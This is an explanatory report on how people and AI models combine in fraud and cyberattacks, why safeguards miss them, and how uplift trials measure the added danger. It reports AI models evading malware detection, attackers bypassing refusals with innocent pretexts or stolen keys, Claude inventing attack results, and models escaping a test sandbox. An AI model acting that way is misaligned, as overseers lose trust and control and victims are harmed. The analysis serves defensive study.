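# AI safeguards against people and AI systems acting together

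## What a human-AI hybrid actor is and what safeguards assume

A human-AI hybrid actor is a person or group and one or more AI systems that together carry out one course of action, each contributing something the other lacks. A scholar who writes a book with constant help from a chatbot fits the definition, and so does a gang that uses one for its letters to victims. The companies that run AI models and offer them to users (providers) protect the public with safeguards such as filters, refusals and account bans. Most of these safeguards assess a single request, account, model or agent's behaviour rather than the whole course of action, so they may miss a harm that a person and a model produce together.

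"Actor" here describes how the work divides. It does not imply that the software has intentions of its own or shares the blame.

There is no settled term for a person and an AI system acting together. Chess players call someone who plays with an engine's help a "centaur", and researchers who studied Twitter used "cyborg" for an account run jointly by a person and a script. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) applies "cyborg" to whole campaigns, in which a central hub issues a political line, software words it differently for each supporter, and real citizens post the results under their own names. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses "human-AI dyad", and *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) refers to human-AI teams. In their misuse reports, providers tend to write about "threat actors" who use a product, a term that omits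 the model's share of the work.

### A fraud made of ordinary parts

In a hypothetical case, a man wants to collect deposits on a flat he has no right to let. He copies photographs from an old sale advertisement and asks a chatbot for a friendly description of a two-bedroom flat near a university. He also asks for Spanish and Mandarin versions because many students come from abroad. Over the next week, he pastes in enquiries and asks for polite answers, then for a short receipt for a holding deposit. He posts the listing from his own account on a rental site, gives out a bank account number, and stops answering once the money arrives.

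Real landlords make every one of those requests. His are part of a fraud because he does not have the flat, but that fact appears nowhere in his conversation with the model, so reading any single message more carefully would not reveal it.

The man supplies the purpose, a name, some money, accounts at the bank and the rental site, and a body that can turn up if a student insists on meeting. The model supplies speed, fluent prose in languages he cannot write, and the capacity to answer fifty enquiries as easily as one. In a more technical scheme it would supply programming too. Real operations divide in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that the company found among users of its model Claude, describes a French advertising agency that published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 invented news sites. The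 agency had the web domains, more than 300 social media accounts and, as far as Anthropic could tell, paying clients. Claude wrote and rewrote the articles. (Few real readers seem to have noticed them.)

Sometimes the person contributes little more than a name. In the campaigns that Kunst and colleagues describe, "identity is authentic, while articulation is synthetic". They cite press reporting that LogiVote, a commercial platform for such campaigns, has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal.

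### Degrees of coupling

Coupling is how tightly the person's work and the model's work depend on each other. The man with the flat is loosely coupled to a chatbot, since he asks it questions and does the rest himself. The coupling would be tighter if he directed an agent, an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps, to post the listing, read the inbox and draft replies for him to approve. In a larger fraud, staff and software would hand tasks back and forth. Software would sort the enquiries and flag the people likely to pay, an employee would phone them, and software would write up the call and queue the next one.

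Anthropic found this whole range in cyber operations. Some users only talked to Claude about code. Others had it run commands while a human picked each target. In other cases, groups of agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, as the company had documented in November 2025 in the GTG-1002 intrusion campaign. Anthropic's clearest case of staff and software working in turns comes from a radio station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator supplied topics and talking points, and Claude turned them into scripts, posts and employment contracts. The operator then had Claude help score the staff's articles for loyalty to the line and recommend whom to dismiss.

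*Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) sorts the degrees by who chooses the tasks and who works out how to do them. It analysed nearly 5,000 exchanges between 244 consultants and GPT-4 as the consultants worked on a business problem. About 60% of the consultants chose the tasks but left much of the method to the model, going back and forth with it constantly. Another 14% decided both the tasks and the method themselves, and 27% left both to the model and accepted its output with small edits or none. Nobody let the model choose the tasks and then did them by hand, though the employee in the invented fraud office does this by telephoning whomever the software flags.

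Two of these findings matter for safeguards. Candelon and colleagues point out that if a company records only the final result, a person who accepted the model's first draft and a person who argued with it for an hour can look identical in the data. Any evidence of coupling would be in how the work was done. The other finding is that tighter coupling does not mean worse harm. Anthropic treats autonomy and severity separately, and several of the most serious intrusions in its report came from operations in which a human directed every step.

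### The path to a model and the safeguards on it

Most people reach a commercial model through a chat application that the provider runs. The provider places a system prompt before the user's first message, giving the model standing instructions about purpose, tone and limits. Software developers usually use an API (application programming interface) instead. The developer writes the system prompt, and the developer's program sends requests with a secret key that identifies the paying customer. People who use the developer's product may have no account with the provider.

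An agent runs a model in a loop until the task ends. In each cycle, the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending an email. The surrounding software, or scaffolding, executes the action and returns the result to the model as new text. To understand one user, a provider may have to combine activity from several ways of accessing its models. Anthropic, for instance, scores an actor's risk using activity in its chat application, coding agent and API.

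The table lists the safeguards along this path in the order a user would meet them, with what each would probably find in the rental fraud case.

| Point on the path | Safeguard | What it examines | In the rental fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Capability tests | The model's performance on dangerous tasks | A model that writes good advertisements |
| Opening an account | Usage policy, identity checks, trusted access | Who the customer is and the declared use | A real customer with a valid card |
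| Request and answer | Request filter | One piece of text, in or out | Ordinary letting correspondence |
| Inside the model | Refusal training | The request and the conversation so far | Nothing to refuse |
| During an agent's work | Agent monitoring, limits on tools, approval by the user | Actions, and sometimes written reasoning | An agent that does as the man asks |
| Over days or weeks | Account monitoring | Patterns across one account or several linked ones | Perhaps one flat under several landlords' names |
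| After the harm | Legal responsibility | The conduct of the user and the companies | A victim and a bank trail |

A usage policy sets out what people may do with a provider's models. The provider enforces it mainly by blocking requests and closing accounts. Trusted access means opening restricted capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. A request filter is a classifier, separate from the model, that blocks text in forbidden categories. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines requests it identifies as harmful.

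The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, groups safeguards by function in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards stop people with access to a model from getting harmful behaviour from it. Access safeguards keep threat actors from reaching the model at all. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective as people find new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its refusals or filters should prevent.

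*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists the places where whoever runs an AI system can monitor its use: the hardware, user interactions, inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations and its written chain of reasoning. None of these covers what a person does on the rental site, at the bank or over the telephone. Watermarks and detectors of AI-written text work beyond the provider's servers, but at best they would show that software wrote the advertisement, which is also true of some honest advertisements. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run on their own machine, avoids nearly all of the provider's monitoring.

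### Four assumptions

Refusals and filters work best if **the harm shows in one request**. This assumption holds for some material because the text or image is itself the harm. Much other material is dual-use, meaning it can serve legitimate or harmful ends, and the request does not reveal which. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of the threat activity it finds in a "gray zone" of translating texts, modifying code and building websites. The company says it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour across interactions. That helps when the pattern forms on its own service, but the October 2025 report describes actors who appeared to use several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats that such activity is seldom confined to one platform.

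Usage policies and bans assume that **the account holder is the person acting**. Stolen API keys are the clearest case where this is false. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, with traffic that blended in with that of the keys' owners. In another case, intruders took a key from a victim's systems and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Stricter identity checks would help against some of this, but not against the campaigns that Kunst and colleagues describe, in which every account holder is a real citizen who posts the content personally, directed by a hub that the audience never learns about. They similarly object that current laws sort accounts into humans and bots, and so have no category for a human who posts a machine's words on someone else's instructions.

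Capability tests assume that **a model tested alone shows the danger**. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* rejects this assumption for misuse, arguing that a focus on the AI alone "would greatly underestimate the risks", and notes that tests for help with bioweapons or misinformation are in effect already tests of a human-AI team. A model that fails a long task at step six looks safe, but a person who can do that step by hand can finish the task with the model's help. The pair can also be safer than the model alone. Radpour argues this for laboratory safety, where an imperfect AI system still catches hazards that tired or inattentive people miss, provided the two tend to make different mistakes. Testing a model alone can therefore underestimate or overestimate the danger, and the size of the error depends on who works with it.

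Agent monitoring is often also based on the assumption that **a misbehaving agent departs from its user's wishes**. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) separates misuse, where "the user is an adversary", from misalignment, where the AI is the adversary, and proposes different defences for each. It says that many real scenarios will mix the two, recommends combining the existing defences for now, and leaves measures designed for the mixture to future work.

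In a hybrid actor, an AI system can do harm by doing what its user wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, start from the common definition of an aligned AI system as one that tries to do what its designers or users want, and conclude that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems that surpass people at nearly all intellectual work, but they think less severe versions of this tradeoff between alignment and misuse risk may exist today. The tradeoff depends heavily on whether the designers' or the users' wishes take priority. A model trained to put its developer's rules above its user's wishes can refuse harmful requests, which in principle eases the tradeoff.

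The same difficulty affects the approval step built into many agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents ask their users to approve actions, which blurs the line between user and overseer. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) separates the two roles, since different people can hold them, and mentions the extreme case of a malicious actor hired as an overseer. A fraudster with a consumer agent doesn't need to be hired, because the overseer's role comes with the account. Writers on oversight more often worry about whether people can keep up with agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), for example, stresses how hard it is to supervise agents that work at superhuman speed and scale. But the man with the flat may be able to keep up with his agent and still approve every message.

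Some AI agents also act in ways that nobody wanted. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study by the network company Cisco's threat research group, Talos, describes the 2026 incident in which OpenAI models left the sandbox of an authorised test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Monitors built to catch such conduct are necessary, but they were not designed for cases where a person willingly works with the AI.

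### Where the evidence comes from

Much of what is known about harmful hybrid actors comes from AI providers' threat reports. These reports are hard to replace because providers can read conversations that nobody else can. But the companies are describing their own products and choosing which cases to include. Anthropic's 2026 cases range from a network of fake dating apps to systems for monitoring dissidents, and the company says they "aren't typical misuse". Larger samples are selective too. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this sample leaves out accounts that escaped detection.

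A provider also can't see what happens outside its service. Once an influence operation goes live, Anthropic can no longer see it and relies on outside research. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could not verify what a malware developer did off its platform. In the rental example, a provider might have the whole correspondence and never learn whether any student paid.

Counts from such sources need careful interpretation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which tries to build an index of AI incidents for insurers, warns that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, so a rise in bans may reflect more abuse or better detection. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, contains little evidence of safeguards working, because public accounts seldom mention controls that held. For 390 of its 487 records, the sources don't report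 how the controls performed. These collections therefore can't be used to estimate how often safeguards succeed.

Logs recovered from attackers' own machines are not limited to the cases a provider selects, and they can cover several companies' models at once. Cisco Talos worked from prompt logs and files that actors had carelessly left behind. The record was incomplete. For one credential thief, the researchers had instructions and tools but no conversation, and they often could not tell whether people who claimed to be doing authorised security testing were telling the truth. Talos judged safeguards much more harshly than OpenAI did. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models consistently refused outright malicious requests, while Talos found that most actors got models to comply without sophisticated methods. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI was describing plainly malicious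 requests, while the Talos logs include many in which the user supplied an innocent reason. The logs also come from people who kept using the tools long enough to leave records.

Unlike threat reports and logs, experiments give everyone the same task and let researchers see all of the work, but they are less realistic. The consultants whom Candelon and colleagues studied knew they were being evaluated, used a model that is now several generations old, and had no victim, nothing to hide and no reason to switch providers when an answer disappointed them. Researchers cannot ethically assign volunteers to defraud tenants, so experiments on harmful human-AI pairs have to use stand-in tasks, and how well a result applies to real crimes depends on how much of the crime the stand-in leaves out.

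## How people and models divide the work in cyberattacks

In a computer intrusion, attackers usually choose a target, study its systems, break into one of them, move from that machine to others on the same network (known as lateral movement) and copy the data they want. In the best-documented operations since late 2025, people have made some of the decisions during these stages and left most of the execution to AI models.

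### GTG-1002 and the approval of each step

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it identifies as Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

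People chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The framework split each operation into small technical tasks, gave them to several instances of Claude, tracked progress and started the next task automatically. Claude studied the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and, once inside, sorted stolen data by intelligence value. It also kept records detailed enough for a different operator to take over. Anthropic has evidence suggesting that the group later handed its access to other teams.

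The operators stepped in at a few fixed points to approve the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of which data to take. Anthropic gives typical times for two sequences. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, exploiting it and exploring the system behind it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the results.

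Anthropic estimates from the volume and timing of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. Requests peaked at several per second, which is good evidence that nobody was typing the commands. But Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much control people had. If Claude had run twice as many scans, its share would have gone up even if people had made all the same decisions. A person who spent only a few minutes on a review could still have called off the attack.

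The operators' reviews were also needed to catch Claude's errors. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and "discoveries" that turned out to be public information. The approval step, which is a safeguard in ordinary agents, therefore made this attack more reliable. Anthropic considers the need to check Claude's results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

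### People who maintain the workflows

In most of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, models executed or coordinated the work directly, while people set the targets and reviewed the results.

One of them, GTG-20006, uses methods and chooses targets that Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage. It planned or ran operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers. Its agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware and, when one did, altered and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again. In the past, a defender who learned to recognise a tool forced its owner to spend time making another. Anthropic argues that automation shifts that burden back to the defender, "at least in theory".

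Agents also ran much of GTG-20006's phishing, from researching web addresses to sending the emails and watching for victims who responded. People mainly edited the stored instructions behind these workflows. They were more involved inside breached networks, where Anthropic describes Claude running commands and moving between machines under the actor's direction. Where the group relied on stored instructions, people had made the important decisions before a particular victim was identified, so a decision to deceive a given official might never appear as a separate human request.

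Anthropic traced the group GTG-10007 to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates in computer and communication engineering. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another. The group targeted roughly 50 organisations. It took student records from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's production systems and retrieved citizens' personal details from a Southeast Asian government agency.

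Its members ran five lines of work in parallel: carrying out intrusions, doing reconnaissance on foreign governments, searching for unknown flaws in security products, developing malware, and building systems to collect intelligence. Saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions let each session resume where the last one stopped. Intelligence collection and the search for flaws continued while the students were away. Thirteen agents gathered material from websites on a schedule, and one research workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

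The students spent their time developing the workflows, reading their output and taking part in intrusions already under way. Anthropic observed this hands-on work only against victims in China, although the automated workflows targeted organisations on several continents. The company doesn't explain the difference. A count of the organisations the group "targeted" therefore includes both those where a student was personally involved and those where only software was used.

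### A stage with nobody in it

In November 2026 Google announced a case in which an AI system could find a weakness and attack it without needing a person's approval in between. The announcement accompanied Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly report on attackers' use of AI, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google's researchers had found an exposed server running exploit_agent, a system that connected several language models. It compared popular web software before and after each security update, identified the flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack and launched it at systems that had not yet installed the update.

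Accounts differ on how much of the intrusion was automated. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an operation with no human involved at any stage. Otto also quotes Google's narrower description, which refers to automating "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee gives a list of automated steps that likewise ends with gaining unauthorised access. The server also held scripts for searching a breached network and removing rival attackers' back doors, but neither Google's description nor Vanderlee's says that this later work was fully automated.

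People were involved with exploit_agent too. Someone set it up, gave it access to the models and left comments in Russian in a configuration file. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (Markovic, 2026) reports that data from victims pointed to an interest in French media, entertainment and education sites. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026), an article for The Hill, reports that Google's analysts put the current threat at "Stage 5" on the company's scale of autonomy, at which models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved.

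exploit_agent also starts from flaws that a software maker has already found and fixed. Attacks on zero-days, which are flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, are a different matter. In September 2026, SecurityBrief Asia reported that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous zero-day pipelines against real targets, and the November discovery does not overturn that. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, told the press that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and at greater scale. Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent had successfully attacked, as Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, points out.

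This stage may lose its human reviewer before others do, probably because attempting a break-in shows whether the code works. If it fails, the system can try again. Errors are still common. After the makers of the PHP programming language patched two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and Otto reports that most did not work and were likely AI-generated. An attacker can tolerate many failures if each attempt takes little effort. There is no such automatic test for deciding whether a stolen document is valuable or whether an intrusion is worth the diplomatic risk.

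Google found that systems of this kind "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, although its researchers expect future systems to leave fewer traces and involve humans less. CyberInsider reports that, in an earlier case, Google found that one financially motivated actor had used several cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours.

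### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned over the year, which gives a broader view than single cases. The sample was not random, because they picked accounts with enough detail to identify the attacker's methods.

The team summarised each account's activity and matched the methods in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This gave 13,873 observations. They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the team acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also saw more users ask for help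 with live operations, including some with low or moderate skill.

Still, preparation was much more common than work inside a victim's network. About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop attack capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and lateral movement distinguished high-risk accounts better than any other technique.

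The 6.5% is the proportion of attackers who had Claude help them move around in a network, not the proportion who got deep into one. An attacker who got malware from Claude and then explored the victim's systems by hand, or with another company's model, would be in the other 93.5%. The figure shows how rarely these users delegated that stage to Claude, and GTG-1002 looks exceptional partly because it did.

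### Why the number of techniques missed GTG-1002

In Guru and colleagues' sample, the number of techniques an account used Claude for was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27). Security analysts have often treated a wide range of techniques as a sign of a capable, well-funded attacker, but GTG-1002, which received the maximum risk score of 100, used Claude for 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

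An entry in the ATT&CK catalogue records that a technique was used, but not who chose it or what followed from it. Suppose one user asks a model for help with 30 separate scripts over six months and tests each by hand, while another has agents select and run 30 techniques overnight, using each result to choose the next move. The two users could have identical lists of techniques. ATT&CK had no entry for a model that chains stages together or changes course on its own, so the ability that made GTG-1002 dangerous did not add to its technique count.

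Guru and colleagues therefore point to scaffolding. The scaffolding used by the group GTG-1002 let Claude run commands, interpret the results and carry an operation from one stage to the next. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security software. According to Anthropic's account of the campaign, the group's own engineering went mainly into connecting them.

This explanation fits GTG-1002 well, but it rests heavily on that one extreme case. The study has no scaffolding score for the 832 accounts, so there is no figure to compare with the 0.27 for technique counts. Access to an agent can't be the whole explanation, because about 80% of the accounts had used Claude Code, and users who worked only through the chat application had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from those of users who worked only through agentic coding tools. If scaffolding matters as much as the study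 argues, the difference must lie in what people build around the agent.

This difference may also be temporary. Anthropic found that anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of GTG-1002's scaffolding. According to Markovic, the FBI warned in November 2026 that attackers had been using one such framework, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. A group that downloads its scaffolding has not shown the engineering ability of one that wrote its own. The presence of scaffolding will therefore become a weaker clue to who is behind an attack, though it still affects what the attackers can do.

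### Whether the attacker's skill still matters

Anthropic and Cisco Talos appear to disagree about how much an attacker's skill affects what they can get from AI. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and concluded that the people who get the most from a model are not necessarily the most sophisticated. In an August 2026 study, Talos concluded that an actor's skill "largely determines" how effectively they can use AI and how much impact they have.

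The two used very different methods. Talos worked from logs and files it had recovered, which came from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Its researchers sorted the activity into three broad kinds (writing malicious software, scaling up criminal operations, and hunting for vulnerabilities), then examined individual operations and in several cases estimated the operator's ability. Talos calls the collection "significant" but doesn't say how many actors it covers, and it didn't calculate a correlation. The table shows four of its cases.

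| Operation in the Talos study | Assessed skill of the operator | The model's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool for overloading websites with traffic | Little understanding of programming | Full development | Basic tool built, followed by constant troubleshooting |
| Bulk-mail platform | Intermediate to advanced with mail; novice to intermediate as a developer | Principal developer and systems engineer | Platform ran with persistent faults, many from the model's own changes |
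| Credential theft by a French speaker | Novice to intermediate as a developer; intermediate as an operator | Turned public research into an automated process | Data from 54 targets; some features did not work |
| Security testing, possibly unauthorised, by a Portuguese speaker | Junior to intermediate in security; weaker as a developer | More than 500 commands, plus code and a report | About 1.9 million password attempts without a login |

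These cases support Talos's view that inexperienced people often end up with something that works badly and they can't improve. At the other extreme, Talos examined Hephaestus, a framework that divided whole intrusions among more than a dozen specialised agents and needed no human action while it carried them out. It compromised several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia.

But Talos's "impact" differs from Guru and colleagues' "risk". Talos asked what the operator built and whether it worked. The Anthropic score measures how concerning a case of misuse is, and its creators state that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Working malware can score high before it harms anyone. The score also counts the model's contribution, which is closer to uplift (the improvement over what the person could do with ordinary tools) than to what the operator achieved in the end.

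The attacker who gains the most ability from a model may not be the one who does the most damage. For example, a novice who could build nothing alone might use a model to make a crude attack tool, while an expert who could already break into companies might use it to do so four times as fast. The novice may have gained more ability, but the expert does far more damage. Studies of uplift and of damage would therefore rank the two in opposite orders, and both rankings could be right.

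Even the correlation of 0.28 is weaker evidence against the importance of skill than it seems. In a simple linear model, skill would account for around 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared is about 0.08). That is small, but with 832 accounts it is very unlikely to be a chance result, and it is in the direction Talos would expect. The choice of accounts may also have lowered the correlation. Every actor in the sample did enough with Claude to be banned and leave a detailed record, so the sample probably includes few people who tried and failed. If many of those people were unskilled, leaving them out would hide part of the effect of skill.

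As another check, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score altogether. The ranking of accounts hardly changed, and the top six stayed in the same order, so the high-risk group is not simply a list of the most skilled users. Skill may still affect whether an attack works.

Talos judged operators' skill and results from the same files, so an operator whose project kept failing would tend to look unskilled, and one with an impressive platform would tend to look expert. This could account for some of the relationship it found between skill and results. Anthropic removed skill from the score before calculating the correlation, which avoids the most direct form of this circularity. But it too has to judge people largely by what they did with a model, and the model may have written the code that makes them look skilled.

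Some disagreement remains, because Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". That is a claim about what attackers can achieve, and it does conflict with Talos. Anthropic's cases are convincing evidence that fewer people can now run a large campaign, but weaker evidence that unskilled people can. The students in GTG-10007 had relevant training, and one was already a candidate for professional offensive work. The lone French-speaking hacktivist had his own custom-built scanner and directed the development of a new exploit, though it is hard to tell how much he could have done without Claude's help.

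Anthropic's better evidence comes from suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion collective. These operators often set a general goal and left the details to the model, and many may not have understood the systems they had broken into. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of extracting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Talos has a comparable case in which a Chinese speaker mostly supplied goals and occasional hints while the model performed over 4,200 actions. The model found a way to watch recordings from live camera services without an account, then tried and failed to take over a server.

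"Skill" also covers several abilities, and models replace some better than others. The bulk-mail operator was a weak programmer, but he knew how mail systems behave. When a report showed that all 2,050 messages sent had been delivered, he recognized that this was implausible and made the model investigate its own work. The GTG-1002 operators needed the same kind of judgement to reject invented findings. By contrast, one would-be vulnerability hunter in the Talos logs kept telling the model to be creative and had no direction to give when it produced nothing useful. In these cases the model took over much of the programming, but it still helped to know what to ask for and when to distrust the answer.

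Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that he sees a similar split. He thinks well-resourced states keep an advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI gives smaller criminal groups cheaper access to work that might once have required a specialist. His view is compatible with most of the evidence on both sides, but it leaves open how much a complete beginner can achieve. Finding out would require measuring people's ability before they use the model and recording what they achieve afterwards. Threat reports and recovered logs rarely show people's prior ability and often omit what they achieved.

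## Testing a model alone and testing a person who uses it

Controlled tests can fill some of the gaps in threat reports and recovered logs. Providers and outside researchers run two kinds of capability test. In a benchmark, the model works alone on a fixed set of tasks, and its score is the number it gets right. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with the model or with ordinary tools such as a search engine, then compare the two groups.

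Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at the task than people who don't. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports on a hacking competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. The AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. But the teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so part of the gap may come from differences between teams that adopt agents early and teams that don't.

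Trial results can change how tightly a provider guards a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's uplift trials contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people.

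### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Researchers can express uplift as a difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with ordinary tools)

They can also divide the first probability by the second to get a ratio. The ratio and the difference can leave very different impressions. Suppose 1 in 1,000 amateurs can finish a hard task with a search engine and 5 in 1,000 can finish it with a model. The ratio is 5, but the difference is only 0.4 percentage points, or four more successes per 1,000 people. On an easier task, a model might raise the success rate from 40% to 60%. The ratio is then only 1.5, but 200 more people per 1,000 succeed.

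The number of extra successes depends on the difference in success rates and on how many people try. How alarming that number is depends on the task, since even four extra successes could be far too many if each could start an epidemic.

Headlines often give only the ratio. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* covers the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone did. A fivefold increase could be a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

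The word "uplift" also has more than one meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers use it mostly for gains in ability that might create risk, while researchers who study human performance use it for any measurable gain. The guidelines avoid "uplift" as a label for studies, partly because it doesn't specify whether the model improved or worsened people's performance.

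### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of novices in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The control group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, but firewalls blocked AI tools. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

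The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference of 1.4 percentage points.

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models made success less likely.

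The trial was too small for its actual success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore fairly good evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence that there was no effect.

Even so, the result surprised many experts, according to a researcher who helped run the trial and described it for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The researcher adds that the trial settled a disagreement about how well novices do unaided, which gives later trials a baseline.

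Someone who succeeded at the laboratory tasks would still be some way from having a weapon. Participants in the trial did not have to acquire materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the separate tasks into one project. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents associated a hypothetical five-fold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

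### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked on biology problems at a computer. The tasks came from eight benchmarks and ranged from multiple-choice questions to programming. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. All of them could search the web, and one group could also use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for part of the study, Claude Opus 4. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them.

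Zhang and colleagues describe the model group as 4.16 times more accurate, and others have repeated this figure. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rather than the success rates. The ratio of the success rates, 17 to 5, is about 3.4. The study was also only partly randomised. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds were assigned at random, but another ten people alternated between working with and without models from task to task.

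The table compares the two biology studies.

| Outcome | Ordinary tools | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Computer tasks overall (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | about 17% | +12 points | 3.4 |

The difference in success rates between people with and without a model was about as large for growing cells as for the computer tasks. The ratios differ widely, mainly because over half of the control group in the laboratory study could already grow cells, while hardly anyone in the computer study's control group could answer the questions. This explains part of the contrast between the studies, but growing cells was the laboratory task with the clearest benefit.

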